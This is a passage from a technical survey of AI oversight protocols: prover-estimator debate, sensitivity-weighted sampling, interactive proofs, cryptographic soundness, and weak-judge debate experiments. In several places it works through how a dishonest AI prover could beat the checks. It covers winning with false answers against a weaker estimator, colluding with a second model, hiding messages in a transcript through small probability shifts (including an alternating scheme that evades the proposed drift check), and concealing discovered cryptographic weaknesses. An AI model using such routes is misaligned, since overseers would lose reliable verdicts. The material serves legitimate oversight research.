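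This definition missed a kind of lie. Suppose a claim is true if a majority of 99 papers support it, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to reverse the majority. If Bob says each paper independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least 17 are wrong is less than one in a million. But he can instead say there is a 20% chance that exactly 17 are wrong, with any 17 equally likely. Each paper still has about a 5% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion now has a 20% chance of being wrong. The original definition does not cover this second answer, because once a few papers have turned out to be wrong, Bob's probabilities for the others are far off.

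The corrected definition looks at the overall probability of each sub-claim, and allows the errors to be correlated in any way:

error in the conclusion ≤ ρ × the largest error in any sub-claim

In the example with 66 papers, ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. Under this definition, ρ is at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends on its sub-claims, because a set of sub-claims that would reverse the conclusion can always be wrong together. Errors can therefore grow from one level to the next, and ρ measures how fast. It resembles K from the theorem about uncertain human judgement, but applies to a single split rather than the whole calculation.

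### Which side may have more compute

An honest prover wins however much compute the estimator has, provided she knows the right answer to every sub-claim that comes up and has a stable way of splitting the claims.

The guarantee in the other direction is much weaker. It says that for any dishonest prover there is an honest estimator who holds her average reward down, and that he is a circuit with at most about

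q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

gates, where n is the length of the question in bits and η is the amount of extra reward that he lets her keep. Each gate may call the prover, which means running Alice herself. For q = 3 and d = 4 the formula gives about 24,600 · n/η², up to a constant factor. Bob therefore needs more compute than the prover he faces, and if Alice's compute grows a thousandfold, so does the cost of each call.

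The error η also has to be small, because an honest Alice's guaranteed reward is only 1/ρ^(d+1). If every split has three sub-claims, all true, and is decided by majority, then ρ is 1.5. To keep wrong answers below 5%, η must be about 0.0013 in the proof, which brings the gate count to about 14 billion for each bit of the question. With 99 sub-claims in a split, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about 10⁸⁹. These are upper limits from a proof, and a much smaller estimator might work as well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how small it could be.

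So prover-estimator debate gives no guarantee that a weaker honest estimator can resist a far stronger dishonest prover. In the factoring example, suppose Alice, the prover, made the number by multiplying two primes. She claims that it is prime, then follows the interval containing a factor down to the last round. Each time, she says that Bob, the estimator, has set too high a probability that the interval contains no factor. Bob has said that the last candidate almost certainly does not divide the number. A person checks and finds that it does, so Alice collects nearly the full stake of the final round, although her original answer was false. In the theorem, Bob can prevent this by querying Alice to find out what she will do, but a real overseer may only have an older and smaller model.

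A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post asked what happens when the prover, Alice, knows where the flaw is and the estimator, Bob, doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes two identical or similar models, and that Bob may need to see Alice's reasoning or context. He wrote that "this won't hold" if Alice is a very different or stronger model.

The guarantee against a dishonest prover also holds only on average over many questions, so a prover could still get away with a false answer on some of them. And the theorem shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Its proof builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers. Nobody has those answers, so a developer would have to find a suitable estimator by training.

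Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to do this. They gave two copies of a language model with about a billion parameters questions about long passages of text, and larger language models judged the final claims. They trained the estimator for up to 100 rounds to match these judgements, and updated the prover every fifth round. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear improvement. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In one transcript, the sub-claims drifted from the original question, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 50%.

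Guan and Hou argue that the failure comes from a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, but they also say that the failure does not refute the theory. They list small models, short debates and noisy rewards as limitations, which suggest simpler explanations. They didn't test obfuscated arguments. Since the prover barely changed during training, the experiment provides little evidence about what a prover would learn if the training worked.

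### Sampling the claims that matter

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposed a simpler protocol. Bob again chooses the sub-claim, but he doesn't need to know which one is false.

Their example is an AI that has carried out a research project in social science and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. People would accept this if a majority of the published papers on the subject were sound and supported the assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice claims that 66 of them do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Without reading any papers, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, about one in four, of picking a false one. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim could have given her the majority, and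 Bob's chance of picking it would have been only one in 50.

To extend this beyond majority votes, Li and colleagues use fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how many questions a computation has to ask. Call a set of sub-claims a sensitive block if reversing all of Alice's answers in that set would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ, and looks for the weights that solve this problem:

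minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

subject to tᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and total weight of at least 1 in every sensitive block

This problem is a linear program. The smallest possible total is ρ, the same number as in the corrected definition of stability. The two agree because every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. Here the dual problem is to find the most a liar can change the conclusion by spreading errors over sensitive blocks, if no single sub-claim may carry more than a fixed amount of error. Bob picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ.

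Every sensitive block of the 66 papers contains at least 17 of them, so Bob gives each paper a weight of 1/17, which makes the total weight ρ equal to 66/17, or about 3.9. The weights do not have to be equal. If the conclusion also depends on the claim that the project's data are genuine, that claim is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, which raises ρ to about 4.9. Bob then picks that claim about 20% of the time and each paper about 1.2% of the time.

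The full protocol repeats the following steps for d levels, with a limit on ρ that everyone knows in advance:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and states whether each is true. If her answers do not lead to her conclusion under the agreed rule, she loses.
2. Bob calculates ρ for this split. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random using his weights, and it becomes the current claim.

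After the last level, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer to it was right and loses otherwise.

If Alice's first answer is false, she loses with probability at least ρ^(−d), whatever she does. At any level where her answer to the current claim is false, let B be the set of sub-claims she has answered wrongly. Correcting the answers in B would give the right conclusion, which is the opposite of hers, so B is a sensitive block. Its weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks a sub-claim from B with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, the next level also begins with a false answer. With probability at least ρ^(−d), this happens at all d levels and the person at the end sees a false answer.

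An honest Alice never loses, so one loss exposes a false claim, and the overseer can repeat the debate. The table shows how many repetitions are needed for a 95% chance of catching a lie in a debate of depth 3, where each claim splits into 99 sub-claims.

| How the sub-claims support the claim | ρ | ρ³ | Debates for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, and all 99 are true | about 2 | 8 | 23 |
| Majority, and 66 of 99 are true | about 4 | 64 | 191 |
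| Majority, and 50 of 99 are true | 50 | 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

The whole argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom level. With 66 supporting papers in each split, 191 human judgements are enough to check it. When all 99 claims in each split must be true, random debates take more judgements than checking every claim once.

These numbers assume that the person at the end never makes a mistake. If people misjudge one claim in a hundred, an honest Alice has about an 85% chance of losing at least once in 191 debates. So the overseer would have to count her losses instead of reacting to the first one, and distinguishing a 1% loss rate from a rate of 2% or 3% takes far more than 191 debates.

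For an overseer whose trusted AI is much weaker than the system it checks, this guarantee is better than the one from prover-estimator debate. It holds on every question, even against a dishonest Alice with unlimited compute. Bob's winning strategy doesn't depend on hers, and he needs only enough compute to find the weights. A simple formula gives them for a vote, but for an arbitrary rule with 99 sub-claims he couldn't list all the sensitive blocks. An honest Alice has a harder task, since she must find a stable argument at each level and know the answer to every sub-claim. People must also be able to see that the rule is sound, for example that a majority of papers is a good reason to accept the assumption.

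### Why a better protocol would need to know more about people

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of the same general kind can do much better. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker that sees the whole structure of the argument and looks up some of the bottom-level judgements. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the bottom-level questions are all different, a checker that looks up m judgements can tell a true conclusion from a false one with an advantage of at most m/ρ^d.

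For each checker, the proof constructs a case in which the conclusion would be reversed if every answer in some set of bottom-level answers were changed. A checker that makes m judgements has at most an m/ρ^d chance of looking at any answer in that set. If it looks at none of them, it sees the same answers whether the conclusion is true or false. To be right at least 95% of the time in both cases, the checker needs at least 0.9 · ρ^d judgements. When ρ^d is 64, it needs at least 58, compared with the 191 that the protocol uses.

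The limit counts both the judgements people make and those Bob predicts, so it applies to the honest side's compute. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the human judgements to one, but the debaters still have to work through all q^d claims.

The result depends on treating human judgement as a black box whose answers can follow any pattern. In the unlucky case, people's answers change on exactly the claims the checker did not look at. Real people's judgements are related to one another, and a protocol might use that. Li and colleagues doubt that the classical proofs with a single powerful machine can be adapted to human judgement. They think a weaker assumption about people might still help, or that a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their own protocol does not do.

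### Proofs in which one bad step is fatal

Limiting ρ means rejecting every fragile argument, including the correct ones. Li and colleagues consider this natural, arguing that people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at every step and would collapse if one judgement were different. If an argument depends on 99 judgements, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. Similarly, scientists who combine many studies often repeat the analysis with each study left out in turn, to check whether the result depends on any single one.

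Mathematical proofs are fragile in this sense, but people rightly trust many of them. A proof with 1,024 lines fails if any line is wrong. If Alice splits it in half ten times, as in the calculation at the start, each split produces two sub-claims that must both be true. ρ is then 2 and ρ^d is 1,024, so Bob does no better than by picking a line at random. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes objected that the 2025 definition of stability ruled out proofs and any other argument in which errors can accumulate. The corrected definition allows them if the overseer sets a high enough limit, but the number of debates then grows with the length of the proof.

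This matters little for formal proofs, because a program such as Lean can check every line exactly and with little compute, so nobody needs a debate about them. People only have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they wanted to know. The argument against fragility therefore holds only where the steps are uncertain.

The difficult cases have a fragile structure and also need human judgement. One is the claim that a code change contains no security hole. A single missed check makes the claim false, so a majority vote over the parts of the program would be the wrong way to judge it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that whoever writes a code change could supply many overlapping tests, so that the case for it does not depend on any one of them. Such tests can show that the code usually works, but an attacker needs only one input that they missed. A formal proof would settle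 the question, but it requires an exact definition of "secure" for that program, and nobody has written one for many programs.

Barnes also wrote that prover-estimator debate does not solve the examples from 2020. The problem was to tell dishonest arguments from honest ones that look the same, since nobody had doubted that a judge could be safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The newer protocol does not tell them apart either. With a limit of 4, it rejects Alice's ten intervals, and it would also reject an honest ten-step proof that the primality test works if every step had to be true. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in 2020 could have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. Irving, in the same discussion, said that later experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem.

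Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use independent evidence as their main method for making a fragile argument stable. They replace each uncertain judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence for it, but the protocol cannot check that the pieces are independent. If 66 papers all rely on the same faulty survey, Alice can truthfully say that most papers support her assumption, and she will win every debate about it even though it is wrong. The overseer has to find out about the survey in some other way. Brown-Cohen and Irving say it is unresolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

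## Proofs with no honest AI to help, and what they cannot guarantee

In every debate protocol so far, a second AI helps the judge because it gains by exposing the first one's errors. Some overseers will not have this help. They may have access to only one strong model, or suspect that their other models would hide its errors. The judge then has to question Alice alone, knowing that she may be lying.

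An overseer could use a smaller program to filter Alice's inputs and outputs. However, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that for some models, no filter much weaker than the model can be fully reliable. Interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since 1985, require Alice to answer random questions about her calculation. If her result is false, she has to make further false statements until she makes one that the judge can check.

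### One random check

Suppose a machine has three switches, each off (0) or on (1). It runs if the first switch is on and at least one of the other two is on. Three of the eight settings make it run, but Alice claims four do. The judge could easily try all eight, but with 100 switches there would be about 10³⁰ settings, and the method below would still take only 100 rounds.

The judge first rewrites the rule as arithmetic. "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. With x, y and z for the switches, the rule is x(y + z − yz), which equals 1 if the machine runs and 0 if it doesn't. The formula also accepts numbers other than 0 and 1, such as 5 or 17. To keep the numbers small, Alice and the judge use only remainders after division by 101.

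1. Alice gives a formula for the number of working settings of y and z, for any x. The true formula is 3x. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3, and hers must add up to 4, so she has to send a false formula, such as 4x.
2. The judge picks a random number for x, say 5. Alice's formula gives 20 and the true one gives 15, so she now has to defend a false total for y and z.
3. They do the same for y and then for z. Say the judge picks 17 and 40.
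4. The judge puts 5, 17 and 40 into the rule, gets 16, and compares this with the value from Alice's last formula.

Alice has to send each formula before she sees the judge's number. A false formula goes undetected only if it gives the right value at that number. These formulas are straight lines, and two different lines cross at most once, so her chance of escaping detection is at most 1 in 101 per round, or about 3% in all. A prime much larger than 101 makes the chance negligible. More compute does not help her, because she can't predict the numbers.

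An honest Alice would still have to add up 10³⁰ settings in the version with 100 switches. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum found a way to use such checks on calculations that an honest machine can feasibly do. They treat the calculation as a circuit of logic gates arranged in layers. Alice makes a claim about the last layer, and a random check turns it into a claim about the layer before, and so on back to the input, which the judge can read. *How to Avoid Debate* restates the cost for a circuit with S gates in D layers and an input of n bits. Up to a constant factor, the judge needs

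σ · (n + D · polylog S)

steps, where polylog S is a fixed power of log S. An honest Alice needs time polynomial in S. A false result gets through with probability at most 2^(−σ), which is less than one in a million if σ is 20.

This holds even if Alice has unlimited compute, and no honest AI takes part, so a gap between an honest AI and a dishonest one doesn't matter. The judge saves the most on wide, shallow circuits, such as one with a billion gates in 1,000 layers. If the calculation is one long chain of steps, D is almost as large as S and the judge saves nothing.

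### When the calculation needs a person

Now suppose the machine runs only if a safety inspector would approve the positions of y and z. The inspector can judge all four combinations of on and off. But in the last step the judge needs the inspector's opinion of y = 17 and z = 40, which are not switch positions. Nobody can calculate the missing value, because nobody can write the inspector's judgement as a formula.

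A proof method relativises if it still works when everyone can put questions to the same black box. Proof by a single untrusted machine does not relativise, but debate does. One machine can convince a judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but once a black box is added, the judge needs two competing machines. *How to Avoid Debate* quotes the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute as saying that a proof method must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. That is a rule of thumb, and relativising is not enough, because the shared black box represents the limits of human intuition but not those of the machines.

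*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) shows that no other single-machine method can work for every calculation. It considers calculations that take t steps and can consult an oracle, which gives random answers, at any step. For some of these calculations, a judge who asks the oracle far fewer than t questions cannot reliably tell a true result from a false one. This holds even if the judge can question the machine back and forth and do a great deal of other computing.

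For example, suppose the output is whether the number of yeses among 1,000 answers is odd or even. Changing any one answer reverses it. A dishonest Alice can run the honest program while pretending that one answer was different. She then sends what an honest machine would send if that answer were different, and the judge can notice only by asking that question. A judge who asks 50 of the 1,000 questions has a 5% chance of catching her. Alice needs no more compute than an honest machine, so the result still holds if she is too weak to break any cryptography.

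A second theorem in the same paper covers problems in which Alice must also supply a solution. Her messages then have to be roughly as long as the solution, even if the judge can ask many more questions. Both theorems rely on random answers, which have no pattern for a judge to use. Barbara and colleagues point out that short proofs exist for some more structured oracles.

### Spot checks on robust calculations

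*How to Avoid Debate*, by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi of MIT, shows that the impossibility result does not apply when the calculation is robust or when the oracle has a simple algebraic form.

A calculation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a survey asks 100,000 yes-or-no questions and reports the majority answer. If the majority always leads by more than 2,000, changing 1,000 answers cannot reverse the result, so the survey is 1%-robust. Alice would have to falsify more than 1,000 answers to change the result, and 459 random checks would find at least one of them with 99% probability. The same number of checks would be enough for a 1%-robust survey of 100 million questions.

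Alice could still cheat by choosing her answers after she learns which ones the judge will check, or by making up the questions. The basic protocol prevents this for nonadaptive calculations, in which no question depends on the answer to another.

1. Alice runs the calculation and keeps a list of every question and answer. She and the judge then carry out a proof of proximity, a type of interactive proof in which the judge needs only a few entries from a long list. It shows that the list is close to one that leads to Alice's result. It ends with a set of entries for the judge to look at, roughly σ/ε of them, and a test that they must pass.
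2. Alice sends those entries. The judge applies the test and puts each question to a person. If any answer differs from Alice's, she loses.
3. Alice proves by the layered method that the calculation really does ask these questions. The method works here because producing the questions involves no human judgement.
4. The judge accepts if all the checks succeed.

Suppose Alice says the result is yes when it is really no. The true list leads to no, and because the calculation is robust, so does every list that differs from it in at most a fraction ε of the entries. Any list that leads to yes must therefore differ from the true list in more than a fraction ε of the entries, so the true entries will almost certainly fail the test. Alice can pass only by sending entries that differ from the true ones, but the second step exposes wrong answers and the third exposes wrong questions. Her total chance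 of success is at most 2^(−σ).

Many plans are adaptive, meaning that later questions depend on earlier answers. In the caffeine review, for example, a study that fails the first screening never reaches the later questions. An early lie therefore changes which questions Alice should ask next, so there are many slightly false lists she could switch between. In the adaptive protocol, Alice must first send a checksum for each level of questions. A checksum is a summary that no two lists close to the true one can share. She and the judge then run one proof of proximity for each level, starting with the last.

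Cryptography reduces how much the judge has to check. Alice compresses her whole list into a short fingerprint and proves that a list with this fingerprint leads to her result. The judge then picks 2/ε entries at random, and Alice reveals them with evidence that they belong to the list she fingerprinted. At 1% robustness the judge needs 200 human judgements. If just over 1% of the list's answers were false, the judge would still miss them all about 13% of the time, and would have to repeat the protocol to be confident.

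The other case doesn't need robustness, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial, a formula like the ones in the switch example. Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes all her questions and another that encodes all the answers. The judge picks a random point, asks the oracle one question at that point, and compares its answer with Alice's. If her polynomials have degree a billion and there are 2¹²⁸ possible points, a false set of answers passes with probability about 3 in 10³⁰.

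This protocol could check a calculation that looks things up in a database, because any database has a polynomial version. Somebody trustworthy would have to evaluate the polynomial at the judge's point, which generally means going through the whole database. No one knows of a polynomial version of a person, and a person faces the same problem as the inspector with a switch at position 17. *How to Avoid Debate* presents this protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

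### What the protocols cost

The table lists the resources the judge needs, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the length of each question and the strength of the cryptography. ℓ is the number of questions in the calculation, and d is the number of adaptive levels. An honest Alice needs polynomial time in every row.

| Protocol | Dishonest Alice may be | Judge's computing time | Oracle questions | Rounds |
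|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered proof, no oracle | Unbounded | σ(n + D) | 0 | D |
| Robust, nonadaptive | Unbounded | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε | D |
| Robust, adaptive | Unbounded | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε | dD |
| Robust, with cryptography | Polynomial time | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | Polynomial time | n | 1 | Logarithmic |

In the robust protocols, the number of human judgements does not grow with the number of questions. If Alice may be unbounded, the judge's computer still has more to do as ℓ grows, but computer time is much cheaper than people's time.

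Robustness is harder to use than it looks from the formulas. The judge has to know ε in advance, and the definition requires robustness on every possible input, so a majority vote does not qualify if it would be close on some inputs. In debate, a limit on sensitivity also excludes arguments that rely on such a vote.

Occasional human errors are as much of a problem here as in repeated debates, because an honest Alice loses if any checked answer differs from hers. Putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer would help, but it would take several times as much human work and would not remove mistakes that most people share. Irving notes that the models behind debate rest on the assumption that the full calculation, with human answers throughout, would give a safe result if anyone had the resources to run it. Single-machine proofs depend on the same assumption.

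### Whether to rely on a second AI

*How to Avoid Debate* argues that debate needs two AIs with equal computational abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them must be truthful. Its main concern is the truthfulness requirement, which depends on Irving and colleagues' premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That premise may be false in a given setting.

Debate researchers had already answered part of this criticism. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* stresses that the truthful side in doubly-efficient debate can have far less compute than its opponent, though it must predict human answers equally well. The criticism applies better to prover-estimator debate, which was designed for similar models. Debate also doesn't require an AI that is truthful by nature, since it rewards winning. But training may not produce a truthful debater, and two models might cooperate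 against the judge, so the objection about incentives still stands.

A second AI is most useful for fragile calculations. In the odd-or-even example, a judge alone with Alice has to check nearly all 1,000 answers. If Bob knows the answers, he can point to the false one, so the judge needs only one human judgement. An overseer without a trustworthy Bob should look for a robust version of the task, perhaps by adding redundant questions. This will not always be possible, for example when the claim is that a program has no security hole.

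Nobody has yet shown how many oversight tasks are robust enough. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves that question, and whether the protocols run efficiently in practice, to future experiments. It also leaves open what to do when the judge cannot describe the calculation, for example, when people want an AI to do something nobody knows how to do.

### Guarantees that depend on cryptography

The protocols in the table that allow Alice unlimited compute have statistical soundness. Her chance of getting a false claim accepted stays below a fixed limit, despite any compute gap or mathematical discovery. The two that use cryptography have computational soundness, which holds only if she cannot solve a particular hard problem.

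For the robust protocol, that problem is finding a collision, meaning two lists with the same fingerprint. Collisions must exist, because there are far more lists than fingerprints, but with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find one. If Alice could find collisions, she might send a fingerprint and decide afterwards which list to reveal.

A longer fingerprint can easily make up for a gap in raw compute. Finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts for a 256-bit fingerprint, and every two extra bits double that number. If Alice has a thousand times more compute than the judge expected, 20 more bits offset the difference. A better method of finding collisions would be much more dangerous, and an AI that found one might not tell anybody.

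AI systems found new attacks on cryptography in autumn 2026. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the most prominent result was a quantum algorithm for certain problems about module lattices, which are grids of points with extra algebraic structure. The problems include some versions of Module-LWE, the problem of recovering a secret from equations that contain small errors. The low-degree protocol relies on a related problem, Module-SIS, which asks for a small combination of given vectors that adds up to zero.

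That is a reason to re-examine the assumption, but not evidence that the protocol is broken. The attack needs a large quantum computer, and CIRG reports that Anthropic found no improvement for ordinary computers. The new attack also takes vastly more computation than older ones when used against the current US standards. Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. The robust protocol needs only a collision-resistant hash function, so the lattice attack does not affect it.

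On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not publish the details, but said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. One of those standards, SLH-DSA, uses only hash functions, which is mildly reassuring. But its designers avoided relying on collision resistance, so it could remain secure even if someone learned to find collisions.

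The system under test may find such weaknesses before its overseers do. A protocol with computational soundness relies on this not having happened, and AI systems now discover such weaknesses in cryptography. When a great deal depends on the verdict, the slower protocols with statistical soundness are safer.

### A correct verdict and a hidden aim

Even perfect soundness ensures only that the verdict is right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) considers a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater truthfully shows that it is, but picks evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms a view on blame, which nobody asked the debaters to argue about.

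A program's choice among correct answers can also carry a message. Suppose a list contains 40 correct answers, 30 in one half and 10 in the other. A program that picks one at random will choose from the fuller half three-quarters of the time, so its answer reveals a little about the list. If it instead deliberately favours one half, it can signal something else while still giving only correct answers.

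Holland and colleagues measure this effect in the debate protocol for uncertain human judgement, where Alice states a probability at every step. Suppose she wants the transcript to reveal a hidden yes-or-no fact. She adds a small amount Δ to each probability if the fact is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. The lines of the transcript then read "yes" slightly more or less often than they should. A reader can learn almost nothing from one line but can infer the fact from a very long transcript.

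Bob objects only to differences of at least 1/(2d), where d is the protocol's accuracy parameter. If Δ is below 1/(16d), Alice's chance of winning hardly changes. For a calculation that should say yes 80% of the time, she still wins between 78% and 82% of debates. The information she reveals is at least proportional to

h · min(1, Δ²T)

where h is the reader's initial uncertainty about the fact, in bits, and T is the number of steps. Doubling Δ makes the information grow four times as fast, but if Δ goes well above Bob's threshold, he objects and Alice usually loses.

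In the protocol's most favourable case, d is 150 and Δ must stay below about 0.04 percentage points. Δ²T then reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, so this method would reveal very little in a 1,000-step debate. The bridge example is more troubling in practice, because one well-chosen photograph could influence the judge more than thousands of tiny adjustments, and the theorem does not cover that kind of selection.

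Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob object to a persistent drift as well as to a single bad estimate. The judge averages the differences between Alice's probabilities and people's answers over the last W steps, and upholds the objection if the average differs from zero by at least 1/(4d√W). An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. If Alice shifts every probability by 1/(d√W) or more, she wins at most one debate in 150.

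Catching a shift of 1/(16d) takes a window of 256 steps. If the judge examines each step as thoroughly as the original protocol examines one, the check takes about five billion human judgements. It also catches only drift in one direction. Alice could signal yes by raising the probabilities at odd-numbered steps and lowering them at even-numbered ones, and signal no by doing the reverse. The differences would cancel out in the average, so Bob would have no drift to report.

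## Experiments with a weak judge and two equally strong debaters

Most proofs about debate assume an infallible judge, but real judges make mistakes, and a debater may learn to cause them. Researchers have therefore had language models debate in front of people and weaker models, and counted how often the judge picks the right answer. In nearly all of these experiments, the two debaters are copies of one model. The experiments therefore test a difference in ability between the judge and the debaters, but not between an honest debater and a dishonest one.

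### How a debate experiment works

Researchers start with questions whose answers they know, and usually offer the judge one right answer and one wrong one. Two copies of a strong model then play the debate game, except that the researchers usually assign each copy an answer to defend. After a fixed number of rounds, often three, a weaker judge picks an answer, and the researchers check the choice against the answer key.

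A judge can be right half the time by guessing, so the judge's accuracy after a debate needs a baseline. One baseline is the same judge answering alone. Another is consultancy, in which a single AI tries to convince the judge. In the usual version, the consultant defends the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, explain that this imitates the worst case of training on human ratings, where raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones. They acknowledge that it is probably an easy baseline to beat, since a judge who believes every consultant scores only 50%. Open consultancy is a harder test for debate because the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and a strong consultant usually chooses the right one.

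People who listen to a single AI may be misled. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were unsure of an answer, language models were as persuasive in arguing for a falsehood as for the truth. Falsehoods were less persuasive only when the person was already confident of the truth. That was uncommon, as people gave just 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

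### Hidden stories and visible problems

The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The debaters could read a science-fiction story and the judge could not. A program checked the debaters' quotations against the story and marked the genuine ones. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. For language-model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. When the researchers generated several arguments and kept the most persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy.

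This experiment creates an information gap between the strong and weak models, which Khan and colleagues say differ only in what they can read. A language-model judge scored 92.5% when given the story, so the weak judge lacked access to the text, not the ability to understand it.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the result held for other kinds of question. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. Three of the tasks hid an article from the judge, and there debate helped every judge except the weakest, although simply showing the judge the article helped more. The other tasks hid nothing. On the text-only ones, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic, the four judges compared with their own unaided answers as follows:

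- GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 4% of the time).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, also did worse.

Debate still beat ordinary consultancy on every type of task. In open consultancy, a consultant who chose the wrong answer convinced the judge about as well as one who chose the right answer, so training on the judge's verdicts could reinforce the consultant's mistakes. In debate, the judge noticed wrong choices much more often but also rejected a few more right ones.

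After 2024, then, it was possible that debate had worked mainly by delivering facts the judge lacked. The experiments of 2026 mostly hide nothing.

### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. One copy of the stronger model wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy acted as critic and could agree or disagree, so neither had to defend something it thought was false. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this setup with open consultancy, which used the same solution and defence but no critic.

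They scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only about 41%. The last column of the table, which comes from reviews of transcripts, shows how often judges that reached a correct verdict had checked the work themselves.

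| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solves alone (debater, judge) | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
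| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two changes are not. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate. In the three successful pairs, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. For training, approving fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because rewarding wrong solutions teaches the model to produce more of them.

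Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better at this than the unaided judge. The judges in those pairs also checked less once a critic was present, and tended to summarise its opinion instead. A difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain why only some pairs benefited, because the difference was almost the same in the first and fourth pairs, about nine points, and only the first benefited.

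Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues call theirs a hypothesis. A month later, they added a set of mathematics problems and described the condition differently. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate beats consultancy when the judge is above a certain level of capability. Both descriptions fit the five pairs, but an overseer would look for a better critic under the first and a better judge under the second.

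Two other findings limit what the experiment shows about debate. First, in the successful pairs, debate brought the judge's score within three points of the critic's own, but the critic was trying to be right. The experiment doesn't show what these judges would have done with a critic that was trying to mislead them. Second, rebuttals made little difference. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time. In the theory, the later rounds matter most because they narrow a huge argument down to one step. These solutions were short enough for the critic to read in full and name the flaw in its opening statement.

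### The same debates before people and AI judges

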